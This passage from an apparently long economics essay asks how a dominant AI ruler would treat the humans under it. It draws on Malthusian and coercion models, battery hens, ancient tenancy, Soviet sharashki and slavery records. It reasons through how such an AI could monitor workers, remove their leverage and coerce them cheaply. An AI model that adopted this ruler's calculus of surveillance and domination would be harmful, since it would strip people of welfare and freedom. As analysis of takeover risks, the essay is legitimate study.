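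c + K(q + i) a year.

We write r for the second term. The ruler now chooses c to minimize (c + r)/λ(c). When λ(c) = √(c − 1), this gives c = 2 + r, so he feeds people better when replacing them costs more.

Suppose a child consumes 1 unit a year for 15 years and then works for 30. K is 15 and q is 1/30. With no interest, r is 0.5 and workers consume 2.5. At an interest rate of 5%, r is 1.25 and they consume 3.25. The interest rate here measures the ruler's impatience, so in this example the more patient ruler feeds his workers less. He is more willing to feed children for years before they can work, which makes workers easier to replace. Patience also gives him more reason to feed children well if that makes them stronger adults, but the example suggests that a long horizon may not always help the people he rules.

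Raising new workers also takes time. If people's work suddenly became ten times as valuable, the ruler would need at least a couple of decades to raise ten times as many adults. Until then he would be in the fixed-headcount case and would gain by letting people consume more. People whose skills take thirty years to acquire would keep their higher consumption for longer. The increase would shrink as the new generation started work, unless something other than time limited their number.

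The population can also grow without the ruler planning it. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when people have more than they need, more of their children survive, and the population grows until each person has only enough again. Suppose N people on a fixed area of land produce 20√N units, and each person needs 1 unit to survive and replace himself. The population grows when people have more than that and shrinks when they have less. If the ruler takes half of what they produce, the population settles at 100. Those 100 people produce 200 units, of which the ruler collects 100 and each person consumes 1.

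If he lowers the tax to a quarter, the population settles at 225, and each person consumes 1. If he keeps the tax at half and the land becomes twice as productive, the population settles at 400, and each person again consumes 1. Everybody lives at subsistence even though the revenue-maximising tax here is only half. The lower tax and the better land increase the population, but the people already alive gain only temporarily.

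Contrary to Malthus's assumption, birth rates in rich countries fell as incomes rose. A population that chooses its own family size might therefore keep its higher income. This offers little protection if a ruler controls reproduction, as in Mohseni's comparison with domestication, because the ruler can increase the population whenever an additional person would produce more than their upkeep requires.

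### Hens

Like the ruler, farmers have long chosen both how many animals to keep and in what condition. Olson's rancher guards his cattle, but the egg industry shows more clearly what happens when the owner wants a product and can vary the number of animals that make it. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (2021) puts the world's laying hens at 7.5 billion, nearly as many as there are people. The industry has preserved the species, but the overwhelming majority of the hens live in conventional cages, where they cannot move about freely or open their wings.

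In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity* (2002), the agricultural economist John McInerney describes the owner's choice by plotting an animal's welfare, as people perceive it, against its productivity. Starting from the wild, both rise at first, because food, shelter and protection from predators are good for the animal and for its output. Past a certain point, the farmer can get more output only by methods that make the animal's life worse. Eventually the strain is so great that the animal cannot survive and production collapses. If nobody values welfare, McInerney writes, it is rational to operate as close to that collapse "as is prudent".

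McInerney offers the curve as a way of thinking and has not measured it. Where farming is already very intensive, he expects that making it slightly less so would reduce output only a little and improve the animals' lives a good deal. An owner who doesn't care about their welfare will not make even that change, because it would reduce output and bring the owner nothing in return. Most countries forbid the worst treatment by law because voters object to it, but the ruler in this argument does not answer to voters.

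Lusk and Norwood (2011) show in *Animal Welfare Economics* that farmers don't necessarily have a financial reason to make animals as happy as possible, even if, as farmers often reply, they can't make money from unhappy ones. In a hypothetical barn of fixed size, a hen's welfare and her egg-laying have a correlation of 0.99, yet hens are happiest with 170 square inches each and lay best with 150.

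| | Most eggs per hen | Most profit per barn |
|---|---|---|
| Hens in the barn | 333,000 | 1.97 million |
| Space per hen | 150 square inches | about 25 square inches |
| Eggs per hen each year | 350 | 108 |
| Eggs per barn each year | 116.5 million | 212.8 million |

The farmer owns the barn and wants the most profit from it as a whole. At Lusk and Norwood's assumed prices of 10 cents an egg and a dollar a hen, crowding raises his yearly profit from about $11 million to about $19 million, even though each hen lays less than a third of the eggs she could. The numbers are invented and more extreme than those of real farms, though not absurdly so. In a piece about their book *Compassion, by the Pound*, Norwood and Lusk (2011) mention American farms that give each hen 48 square inches, about half a sheet of letter paper.

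The formula behind their example also implies that if the price of eggs doubles, the most profitable space per hen falls from 25 square inches to 18, so more valuable output makes the hens worse off. When the number of people was fixed, more valuable work raised their consumption, because more consumption was the only way to get more work. In the barn, space is fixed and hens are easy to add, so the farmer fits more hens into the same space when eggs are worth more. According to O'Keefe, in *Relationship between hen welfare and egg production*, chicken and turkey producers put more birds in a house when margins are strong and fewer when margins are poor. People would be in the hens' position if a ruler had plenty of people but had to ration land or energy among them.

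The more an animal costs to replace, the better it pays to treat it, and the same is true of people. In the barn example, doubling the cost of a hen raises the most profitable space per hen from 25 square inches to 36. Humane Society International's *HSI Producer Economic Survey* (2024) found that raising young hens was egg producers' second-largest expense, after feed. A hen is old enough to lay at 16 weeks, but a person takes many years to become useful, so human workers should be worth considerably more care.

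On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a preference purely for eggs gives nobody a reason to take good care of chickens. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and some of those people must have power. For example, in the University of Reading's *Higher animal welfare will boost income for UK farmers*, about two thirds of British household food shoppers said that animal welfare influences what they buy. A farmer can then earn more by treating animals well because shoppers care about the animals, but an AI ruler has no customers who would pay it more for treating its workers well.

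Yudkowsky and Soares also note that farmers bred hens that lay faster, and meat birds whose breasts grow so large that some cannot walk. In the model, breeding changes the curve λ(c) itself. Bliss and Stern observed that an employer who thought only about calories would prefer lighter workers, who need less food both at rest and at work, but they found this implausible as a description of real employers. An owner who controls breeding could select for lighter workers over generations. If bare survival in the first worked case took 0.8 units instead of 1, cost-minimising consumption would fall from 2 to 1.6.

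### Healthy and contented workers

Good treatment can raise output, so the example of the hens does not settle the matter. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* lists lower mortality, better health, better products and less need for medicine among the ways it can increase a farmer's profit. O'Keefe reports a preliminary trial at Michigan State University in which hens with 116 or 144 square inches each laid slightly more eggs than hens with less room. A ruler would make such improvements without being asked, because he would gain from them.

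He would also stop when they no longer paid. *How can economists help to improve animal welfare* argues that the cheap, free or profitable improvements have largely been made already, and that many of the remaining ones, such as giving animals more space, are harder to agree on. Sumner, an economist who studied egg production for California, estimated that keeping hens without cages costs at least 20% more. These hens eat more, lay fewer eggs and die more often. So a life that most people would consider better for the hen doesn't always make her more productive, or even healthier. Lusk and Widmar (2019), in *Economics and Markets for Animal Welfare*, call the belief that welfare and profit rise together the "animal welfare fallacy".

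The best measurement in people comes from a randomised trial among cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Schofield (2014), in *Essays in Development and Health Economics*, found that drivers who received an extra 700 calories a day did better on physical and mental tests. By the fifth and final week, they were also working and earning 10% more.

If the ruler can vary the number of drivers, he would provide the extra 700 calories a day, which yield 10% more work, only if they raised the cost of keeping a driver by no more than 10%. If food were the only expense, the driver would already have to be eating at least 7,000 calories a day, which nobody in the trial can have done. But food may be a small part of what it costs to keep somebody. If a driver eats 2,000 calories a day and food makes up a quarter of his keep, the extra food adds about 9% to the total, so it is just worth providing.

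Five weeks may also be too short to show the full benefit. The body stores energy, so a worker can go hungry for a while before he slows down. RICE Institute's *Working to eat, eating to work* describes a study by Anil Deolalikar, who followed the same people in South India over time. Their wages did not rise or fall with changes in what they ate from one period to the next, but the wages of people who lost weight were more likely to fall.

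The trial therefore supports giving underfed people a decent diet, but gives much less support to anything beyond that. A comfortable house, a short working day or a long retirement might each raise the cost of a worker by 50%, and would then have to raise his output by 50% to be worthwhile. An effect of the size Schofield found would cover a fifth of the added cost. If the number of workers is fixed, the ruler can be more generous, because the extra work only has to be worth more than the food or the house. If a driver's output were worth a hundred times his keep, a 10% rise would pay for a great deal of comfort.

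Stiglitz lists several reasons besides nutrition for employers to pay well. Good pay makes recruitment easier and attracts better applicants. It discourages workers from leaving, which saves on training, and makes them afraid of losing the job. It can also make them work harder because they feel fairly treated. Most of these reasons depend on workers having somewhere else to go. Stiglitz notes that firms would not need higher wages to reduce turnover if they could bind workers by contract, but most countries forbid indentured servitude. A ruler with no rivals has already bound everyone, so he saves nothing by paying more than another employer would.

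The workers' health and goodwill would still matter to the ruler. Keeping them healthy takes fairly few resources, and for physical labour the benefit seems to level off at a consumption not far above subsistence. It is harder to estimate how much goodwill would require. A porter can carry a full load for a master he hates, but a teacher or an engineer can hold back a good deal of effort without anyone noticing. If the ruler needs such work and only a limited number of people can do it, he might have to let them live well, unless fear would motivate them as well as contentment.

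## Ask whether the work can be forced

In the tax model, people decide how hard to work, so the ruler has to let them keep part of what they produce. In the feeding model, the ruler hands out food and people always work in return. A ruler who can see how hard each person works, and punish anyone who slacks, can use the feeding model and give people only the cost-minimising consumption. A ruler who can't see this has to reward effort in some way.

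A ruler who cannot tell what a worker is doing has to pay him more than the least that would get the job done under full observation. Economists call the extra an information rent.

### What a hidden harvest is worth

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) calculates this rent for a farmer in the ancient Near East. His plot yields 1.1 units of grain if he works hard and conditions are good, as they are in four years out of five. Otherwise it yields 0.6. He needs 0.5 to live through the year, and hard work takes another 0.1. The ruler sees the crop but not the work, so a crop of 0.6 could mean a bad year or a lazy farmer.

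The ruler has to leave the farmer 0.6 whatever happens, because a farmer who works hard needs that much to last until the next harvest. But a lazy farmer would also get 0.6, and would save the 0.1 that hard work uses up. The ruler therefore adds a bonus of 0.125 after a good crop. A hard-working farmer earns it four years in five, so it adds an average of 0.1 a year, just enough to make up for the work. He gets an average of 0.7 a year in total, of which 0.1 is information rent.

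Suppose the ruler also has some sign of the year's conditions, such as the height of the river. If the crop is poor in a year when the sign was good, he can evict the farmer, who becomes a servant in town. The fear of eviction replaces part of the bonus. If the sign is never wrong, the farmer's rent falls from 0.1 to about 0.03.

The sign doesn't have to be perfect to do most of this damage. The ruler loses two average crops when he evicts and replaces a farmer, so he won't do it if he would often be mistaken. With these numbers, the formulas imply that he starts evicting people once the sign is right about 84% of the time. The farmer's rent then drops at once to about 0.035, and further improvements in accuracy reduce it only slightly more. A farmer who always works hard also now has a 3% chance each year of losing his land by mistake.

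The rent also stays the same when the harvest grows, because it depends on how burdensome hard work is for the farmer. If good years became ten times as productive, he would still get 0.7 and the ruler would take the rest. Unlike the workers in the tax model, the farmer either works hard or doesn't, so once he does, the ruler gains nothing by giving him more.

Mayshar and colleagues use the model to explain why three ancient civilisations treated farmers differently. In Egypt, the Nile flooded the fields once a year, and conditions were much the same throughout each basin. Officials recorded the height of the flood as early as the third millennium BC, and by the Middle Ages the government could predict its revenue from the reading. Egyptian farmers generally didn't own their land, village heads could move them to other fields, and the few private leases that survive from antiquity ran for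 a single year.

Northern Mesopotamia depended on rain, which fell unpredictably on uneven ground, so a landlord could learn little about one farmer from his neighbour's crop. Many families there owned the land they worked, and states stayed small. In southern Mesopotamia, the local elite controlled the canals and knew how the fields were doing. Farmers were tenants, as in Egypt, but the distant king lacked this local knowledge and needed the elite's cooperation to collect taxes. His ignorance therefore benefited the elite but not the farmers.

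The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. Much of what historians know about Egyptian tenancy comes from the medieval period or later, and Mayshar and colleagues only conjecture that the pharaohs set taxes by the flood as medieval governments did. Other scholars think Egyptian rulers could take so much because the desert stopped peasants from leaving. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this fits Egypt, but object that it doesn't explain the difference between northern and southern Mesopotamia. Both explanations could be partly right. Like the Egyptian peasants, the people in Thompson's model could not escape, whether or not their AI could tell how much they were able to produce.

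### Why masters paid some slaves

The output of some work, such as a harvest, is easy to measure, but the quality of other work may not show for years. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) distinguished effort-intensive work from care-intensive work. Every job takes some of both, but hauling ore is mostly effort and pruning a vine is mostly care. The threat of pain makes people work harder, but it also makes them anxious and therefore careless. Threats therefore work better for effort-intensive jobs, and rewards for care-intensive ones.

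Plantation gang labour is an example of effort-intensive work. According to the National Humanities Center, planters divided cultivation into simple tasks that field hands performed in lockstep, under an overseer or driver with a whip. Fenoaltea notes that in the silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free.

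Fenoaltea also compared the value of the property that a careless or resentful slave could ruin. It was about a quarter of the price of an average slave on an American plantation, while a slave in a Roman vineyard looked after improvements worth roughly five times his price. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and advised owners to keep slaves in the infirmary even if they were pretending to be ill.

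Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* explains the same pattern by how easily the master can tell whether a slave has worked. A threat that works costs him almost nothing, because he doesn't have to carry it out, whereas he has to pay a reward every time the slave does well. So if he can easily tell, he uses threats. If he often misjudges, he punishes slaves who did nothing wrong and harms people he has paid to buy and train. Rewards then become cheaper than threats. In Rome they could be enormous, and some freed slaves became richer than senators.

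The most important reward was freedom. By Fenoaltea's rough figures, Roman masters in the first century BC freed slaves at about ten times the American rate of the 1850s. Temin argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (2001) that the prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to cooperate with their owners. Dari-Mattiacci reports in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves whose work was hard to observe were more likely to gain their freedom.

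The two explanations fit much of the same history but imply different effects of better supervision. If masters paid the vine-dresser because they couldn't tell whether he was being careful, a master who could see every cut would stop paying him. But if they paid him because frightened people prune badly, watching him more closely wouldn't help and might make his work worse. Both explanations are probably partly true, and I don't think the Roman evidence can separate them, because the jobs that needed the most care were often the hardest to supervise.

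### More valuable work, more coercion

The ruler can also use threats to make people accept terms they would otherwise refuse. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who first invests in "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusal painful, and then offers a worker a wage if a job succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If the worker refuses, he gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the life he could have elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do him before he gets away. If he accepts, he chooses his effort a, which is the probability that the job succeeds, and bears a cost c(a).

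The employer offers just enough to stop the worker from leaving, so the worker's welfare is ū − g. An extra unit of g lets the employer pay one unit less when the job succeeds. This happens with probability a, so the unit saves him a on average. If g units of threat cost him ηχ(g), where η measures how expensive coercion is, he keeps adding threats until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

ηχ′(g) = a.

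The harder people work, the more an employer gains by threatening them. Suppose a successful job is worth 2 to the employer and ū is 0.2. Effort a reduces the worker's welfare by −ln(1 − a) − a, and threats of strength g reduce the employer's profit by g²/2. A worker with no pay, no strain and no punishment has a welfare of zero.

| Situation | Chance of success | Wage for success | Worker's welfare |
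|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 52% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Threats | 60% | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| Threats, and ū rises to 0.5 | 55% | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Threats, and success is worth 4 | 76% | 0.86 | −0.56 |
| Threats, and the employer sees and dictates effort | 72% | 0 | −0.56 |

When the worker's alternatives improve by 0.3, he gains slightly more than 0.3, because the employer now asks for less effort and threatens him less. When his work becomes twice as valuable, his pay rises but he is worse off, because the employer threatens him more and gets more work out of him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coerced labourers can earn about as much as comparable free workers and still have low welfare.

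This weakens the argument that people would do well if their work were very valuable and their number limited. They would consume more, as the argument predicts, but harder work under worse threats could offset some or all of the gain.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the employer can see effort. He doesn't need to pay for success, and in this example he pays nothing, though he would still have to provide food, which the model leaves out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that with perfect monitoring, punishments would never take place, since everyone would comply. A workplace could therefore have no visible cruelty because its threats are completely effective.

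A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It makes output scarcer and more valuable, so employers coerce more. But it may also raise wages where employers don't use force, which gives workers a better place to escape to, so employers coerce less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in western Europe after the Black Death, when serfs could leave for the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns and sold grain to the west, and landlords there imposed more forced labour as the population fell. Under a dominant AI with no rivals, people would be in something like the position of the eastern workers, except that they would have nowhere to escape to.

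Coercion also gives workers a reason not to learn skills, or to hide the ones they have, because a worker who becomes more useful to his employer attracts more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why coercion is rare in work that needs care and skill. This problem for employers helps skilled people at least a little. A ruler who wanted people to spend ten years learning something useful only to him might have to promise them a better life in return and convince them he would keep the promise.

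### Scientists behind barbed wire

The Soviet Union did get skilled work from prisoners. From 1930 to the 1950s it ran secret research and design bureaus, known as *sharashki*, within the Gulag labour camp system. In one early case, the secret police took over a convent in Suzdal and made about nineteen leading specialists in plague and tularaemia work there on biological weapons.

Life in a *sharashka* was much better than in an ordinary camp, mainly because the prisoners did no hard labour. According to *Sharashka*, the state released some of them during and after the war. But the prisoners had not chosen to be there or to work on their projects, and their results usually appeared under other scientists' names. The authorities did not always recognise a useful prisoner in time. They sent Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, to a gold mine in Kolyma, and he nearly died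 there before they moved him to a design bureau.

The better conditions worked partly because the prisoners knew the alternative. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes specialists awaiting their sentences in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in 1937, who could expect exile to Siberia at best. A warm room and a drawing board are a large reward to a man who would otherwise be felling trees, so the ruler can motivate skilled captives with small comforts if he keeps others in much worse conditions. Eviction works the same way in the model of the ancient farmer. Mayshar and colleagues assume that evicted farmers end up in towns, where they may not earn enough to raise children.

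Building the Soviet atomic bomb also required skilled construction workers. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* explains that prisoners had previously done fairly simple work, such as logging, mining and digging canals. Most inmates of the prewar camps were too worn out for the atomic sites, so the state had to use other prisoners. The buildings these prisoners put up were better than those built in the 1960s and 1970s.

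So captives can do work that needs judgement, though the ruler may have to treat them much better than ordinary prisoners to get it. It is harder to tell how much of their effort the better treatment produced. Many of the scientists cared about their research or wanted their country to win the war, and a ruler that people saw as an alien conqueror could not count on either motive. We also don't know what the same people would have produced if they had been free.

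### A ruler that watches all the time

Dari-Mattiacci writes that the limit on a master's use of punishment depends on his monitoring technology. An AI could watch every worker at once, compare thousands of people doing similar jobs, and estimate how much each could have done that day. This would give it something like the Egyptian flood gauge for most kinds of work.

Employers already use software to count tasks, time pauses and track vehicles. In 2004, the economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard reported that American truck drivers became less likely to own their trucks when on-board computers began to record how they drove. Mayshar and colleagues describe the same pattern in ancient farming, where people lost control of the land when others could easily observe their work. But a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, found that electronic monitoring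 increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance.

These workers could resign, and their employers couldn't starve or imprison them. The studies are therefore only weak evidence about captives, and any conclusions about an AI ruler are inferences.

I expect information rents would mostly disappear for work that an AI can measure. The farmer lost about two thirds of his rent as soon as the ruler's information was good enough to act on, so the AI would not need perfect information. People who carried, dug, assembled or followed instructions would then get close to the cost-minimising consumption. The revenue-maximising rate would no longer matter, because the AI would not need to offer them a share to get them to work.

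But this is also the work that machines are most likely to take over. An AI that still needed people might need them for things it couldn't do or judge well itself, such as an honest opinion, an original idea or a decision in an unfamiliar situation. If it can't tell good advice from bad, watching the adviser closely won't help much. Even when an AI can check the result, it may not know how hard the task was. If a mathematician finds no proof after a year, the AI may be unable to tell whether she was idle or the problem was too difficult, just as the ruler couldn't tell why the harvest was poor without knowing the weather.

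Such people could keep an information rent, and if Fenoaltea is right about fear, the AI would also have a reason to keep them calm. It might give them decent housing, safety and some control over their day. It wouldn't have to free them, and the *sharashki* suggest that being treated better than other captives could do much to keep them calm. The rent would last only until the AI learned to judge their advice, which it might do after seeing enough of it.

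The rent would go to the people whose judgement the AI needed, and perhaps to their families if threatening the families made the work worse. Everyone else would gain only if the AI couldn't tell who had something valuable to offer and had to treat them all well to find out.

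## Check the record of owners: slavery and forced-labour camps

An owner has a larger stake in people's work than a king who taxes them. The owner takes everything they produce, pays for everything they eat, and can often sell them. If a stake in output protects people, it should have protected slaves better than almost anyone, and slave-owners often said that it did. Their record is relevant to Thompson's model because he remarked that enslavement fits it.

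### The owner's interest as a defence of slavery

The American abolitionist Theodore Weld, in *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), reported the usual defence of slave owners, that only fools and madmen wantonly destroy their own property, so self-interest would lead owners to treat their slaves kindly. Doddington's *Self-interest, Slavery, and the Exploitation of Elderly Slaves in the American South* quotes the proslavery writer George Fitzhugh, who went further. He claimed that northern employers worked a man from infancy to old age and then turned him out to starve, while in the South children, the old and the infirm did no work at all and had every comfort.

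Weld replied, in part, that the defence applied to fewer people than its proponents supposed. He listed slaves whom an owner gained nothing by treating well, including the old, the worn-out and the incurably ill. He also listed slaves who had been hired out, since the hirer lost nothing if they came back in poor health, and those working under overseers whose pay depended on the size of the crop. Such an overseer is much like a roving bandit, even though he works on a stationary bandit's land. He gains from this year's harvest, and someone else bears the loss if the workers are exhausted by next spring.

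Weld also argued that owners had an interest in treating most slaves cruelly, including healthy ones. His book, which the American Anti-Slavery Society published in its series *The Anti-Slavery Examiner*, includes a report about Louisiana sugar planters. Sugar needed about twice as much labour in the boiling season as in the rest of the year. Planters could avoid keeping a second set of workers by driving one set day and night through the boiling, and they reckoned they could afford to use up that set every seven years. This is a second-hand story from a hostile witness, but the planters' calculation is sound if replacements are cheap enough.

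According to Weld, slaveholders treated people worse than cattle because a person has a will of his own. He wrote that resistance from someone an owner regarded as property enraged him, and that flogging a runaway also frightened everyone who might follow. Cruelty out of rage went against the owner's self-interest, but flogging to frighten others could serve it, even when it ruined the person flogged, because the owner got more work from everyone else.

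Weld was collecting evidence against slavery, so we cannot use his book to estimate how common each abuse was. But he took much of the material from southern newspapers, including advertisements in which owners described scars and brands to help readers recognise runaways. Economic historians have since measured some of what he described.

### What happened to people who could no longer work

Prices give a rough idea of when the owner's interest began to fade. Doddington cites Daina Ramey Berry's finding that enslaved people's market value fell from their mid-thirties and that owners generally thought of them as old from about forty.

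On a large plantation, old women could cook and mind the children so that the mothers could go back to the fields, and old men could work as watchmen, gardeners or carpenters. Owners called this a kind of retirement, while former slaves usually described it as a way to get more work out of the younger adults. Many owners had too few people for this. Even in the cotton regions of the Deep South, half of all enslaved people lived on holdings of fewer than 32 slaves. An owner who needed every slave in the field had a financial reason to get rid of anyone who could not work there.

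Some owners did this by setting old people free. The mother of James Watkins, a former slave, was seventy and infirm when her owner freed her with an allowance of a peck of corn a week. Other owners moved away and left old people behind. In South Carolina in the 1850s, Marcus Tuttle went to seek his fortune and left Burrell, a blind man of seventy, on the public road. Others sold people before their value fell further. In Florida, the administrator of one estate asked a court for permission to sell a woman of 35 and a man of 55 because both were "advanced in age".

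Lawmakers expected owners to behave like this. States that let owners free their slaves often required a bond guaranteeing that the freed person was not old, ill or unable to earn a living, and they put the start of old age anywhere from 35 to 55. They wanted to punish abandonment and to spare white taxpayers the cost of supporting old people. Getting rid of old slaves was a practice far older than the United States. The Roman statesman Cato advised farmers to sell them along with worn-out oxen and old tools. Plutarch thought this showed a mean nature but did not deny that it happened.

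Doddington does not try to count these cases, and court petitions naturally record the ones that went wrong. Most old people probably stayed where they were and lived on very little, but when owners did provide for them, they seldom did so because they expected to profit. The abandoned relied mostly on relatives, free Black neighbours and charities to survive. In Charleston, Sarah Grimké found that nearly all the sick and aged Black people who applied to one benevolent society were slaves whose owners had cast them out.

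### Small children and large adults

Children are a harder case for the counterargument, because a healthy child will become a worker, so an owner who looks far enough ahead should want to feed him. The best evidence on whether owners fed enslaved children comes from shipping records. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and captains who moved slaves between American ports then had to list each person's age and height, so that officials could tell them apart from people smuggled in from abroad.

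Steckel (1986), in *A Peculiar Population*, used the heights of about 50,000 people from these lists. Young children were shorter than roughly 98% of children today, which places them among the smallest populations ever measured. They grew unusually fast in their teens, and the men reached about 67 inches, only an inch or so shorter than northern white soldiers and taller than many Europeans of the time. Steckel concluded that the children were exceedingly poorly fed and the workers remarkably well fed.

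Death rates follow the same pattern. The figures below are Steckel's estimates of deaths per thousand people who entered each age group.

| Age | Slaves | United States population |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 350 | 179 |
| 1 to 4 | 201 | 93 |
| 5 to 9 | 54 | 28 |
| 10 to 14 | 37 | 19 |
| 20 to 24 | 40 | 39 |

At these rates, fewer than half of slave babies reached fifteen, but a twenty-year-old slave was about as likely as other Americans of that age to survive the next five years. Some plantations were much worse. Doddington puts infant mortality at 90% on the South Carolina rice plantation of Charles Manigault, who later wrote that slavery had rested on kind personal feelings between masters and slaves.

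The damage started before birth. Steckel's *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* uses children's heights to estimate an average birth weight of about 5.1 pounds, comparable with the poorest populations of developing countries in the mid-twentieth century. *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* traces the low weights to seasonal disease, poor food and hard work during pregnancy, which was most intense at planting, hoeing and harvest. Soon after birth, babies received starchy supplements in insanitary conditions.

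Poor populations of the twentieth century do not show this combination of very small children and fairly large adults. Children in families that are simply short of food usually stay small for life. Steckel suggested that slavery may have created an unusual distribution of food between ages.

*Optimal food allocation in a slave economy* (Rees, Komlos and colleagues, 2003) models an owner who chooses how much to feed a slave at each age so as to maximise his own wealth. Food lets a person work today, and it helps a young person grow into someone who can do more work later. The owner's best plan depends on the price of food and the value of the slave's work.

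A rough calculation shows why such an owner might neglect small children. Suppose he can spend a dollar on food for a boy of fifteen, who works, or for a boy of five, who will not work for ten years. If he could earn 8% a year on his money elsewhere, a dollar spent on the younger boy has to bring back 2.16 times as much as a dollar spent on the older one. Steckel's death rates imply that 9% of five-year-olds die before they are fifteen, which raises the required return to about 2.4 times. For a child of one, it is about four times. And if a hungry child can catch up later on a worker's ration, much of the early food adds nothing to the adult's strength.

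For a ruler patient enough to use an interest rate of zero, food for a five-year-old would have to return only about 1.1 times as much as food for a fifteen-year-old boy, and food for a one-year-old about 1.4 times as much. So if American owners starved children because the return came too late, an AI that valued the distant future would probably feed children better. Children who died before they could work would be a loss to it.

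The model shows that a wealth-maximising owner could have chosen this pattern, but not that owners did. Owners knew little about infection or infant feeding, and some of the deaths surely cost them money. Slave traders may also have picked tall adults to ship, which would exaggerate how much people caught up in height. The evidence for high death rates among the children does not depend on the heights.

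### How well did the workers live?

The best-known attempt to measure the adults' living conditions is *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. They condemned slavery on moral grounds but argued that it was an efficient business whose owners fed and housed their workers fairly well. They estimated that slaves consumed about 4,185 calories a day in 1860, more than the free population did in 1879, and that a typical field hand received about 90% of the income he produced over his lifetime.

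The second figure, which seems to vindicate the owner's-interest defence, comes from how Fogel and Engerman counted costs. They charged the cost of raising children, including those who died, plus interest, against the work of those who survived. On this accounting, an owner did not recover his outlay until a slave was about 26. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch instead compared what slaves on large plantations consumed with what the plantations produced, and found that the slaves received little more than a fifth of the output.

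Both figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. The first applies interest, which gives more weight to the costs of childhood and less to the profitable years. It also counts food eaten by children who died as income for the workers who survived, so the second figure is more informative about how those workers lived.

Critics also attacked the other estimates. Sutch objected that Fogel and Engerman had estimated the diet from the food that large plantations grew, assuming that slaves ate most of what was left after other uses. Even if the calorie figure is correct, it reflects hard labour as much as comfort.

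Fogel and Engerman used the diary of a Louisiana planter, Bennet Barrow, to calculate an average of 0.7 whippings per hand per year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that Barrow owned fewer people than they had assumed, which raises the average, and that the same diary records a whipping every four or five days. A hand might go a year without being whipped and still see dozens of whippings. That fits what Weld wrote about punishment as an example to others, and it would suit an owner who wanted to frighten everybody while injuring few.

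Emancipation provides evidence that does not depend on diaries. Once they could choose, freed people worked much less than they had as slaves. Ransom and Sutch estimated that hours worked per head of the rural Black population fell by 28% to 37%, as women and children left the fields and men worked shorter days. The freed people were poor, so they must have valued this time highly. Owners had no reason to allow them more of it than they needed to recover for the next day's work.

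### When planters could no longer buy replacements

Slaves in the British Caribbean were even more valuable to their owners than those on the American mainland, at least when sugar profits were high, and they died much faster. Ships landed about 2.3 million Africans in the British islands, yet only about 670,000 slaves lived there when Parliament ended slavery in 1834. North America received about 390,000 and had nearly four million slaves in 1860.

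Planters openly discussed whether to buy enslaved workers or breed them. As an invented example, suppose a child costs £3 a year to keep for fourteen years and an adult costs £50 to buy. Without interest, the child costs £42 and is cheaper. At 8% interest, the child costs about £73 by the time he can do a full day's work, not counting the mother's lost labour or the children who died. So a planter who needed a quick return on his money worked women hard through pregnancy and bought adults from arriving slave ships.

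In *The Slave Power*, published in 1862 during the American Civil War, the Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes argued that a master has some economic reason to preserve a slave's life only while the slave is hard to replace. Once a slave trade supplies replacements, it becomes more profitable to get as much work as possible out of each person in the shortest time.

Many British abolitionists expected that if Parliament closed the Atlantic slave trade, planters would have to treat enslaved people well enough for the population to sustain itself.

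Planters did respond, and some started early, because the price of a new slave roughly doubled in the second half of the eighteenth century and abolition began to look possible. J. R. Ward describes the changes in *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* (1988). Planters bought more food, built hospitals and paid doctors. Jamaican law excused a mother of six living children from hard labour. A 1798 law in the Leeward Islands restricted the work that owners could demand from women late in pregnancy. Midwives and overseers earned rewards for babies who survived.

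The results were modest. Around 1750, deaths among Jamaica's slaves exceeded births by perhaps two or three per cent of the population each year. After 1817, when owners had to register their slaves, the gap was about half a per cent or less. Barbados, where most slaves were already island-born, had more births than deaths. But the number of slaves in Jamaica fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to about 311,000 in 1834, and the new sugar colonies of Trinidad and Demerara did worse.

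Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with treatment. Newly arrived Africans died at very high rates, so the average death rate would have fallen when slave ships stopped coming even if planters had changed nothing.

Planters wanted enslaved women to have more children, but they also wanted them to keep producing sugar. With no new arrivals, the workforce aged and women made up a growing share of the field gangs, so a planter who excused a pregnant woman from digging cane holes lost a larger part of his remaining labour. Sasha Turner's *Contested Bodies* (2017) describes this conflict in Jamaica. Planters tried to raise the birth rate while limiting mothers' time away from work, and they punished women whom they blamed for the deaths of infants.

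On the American mainland, some owners saw more reason to look after the people they enslaved. Thomas Jefferson told his steward in 1819 that a child raised every two years brought more profit than the crop of the best labouring man, and that overseers should let women look after their children. This is the owner's-interest argument at its most successful, because mothers got some time with their babies, but the same interest made those babies something for Jefferson's heirs to sell. Between 1810 and 1860, traders and migrating owners moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the cotton lands further south, and demand was highest for those aged fifteen to twenty-five.

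### Bread by the gram

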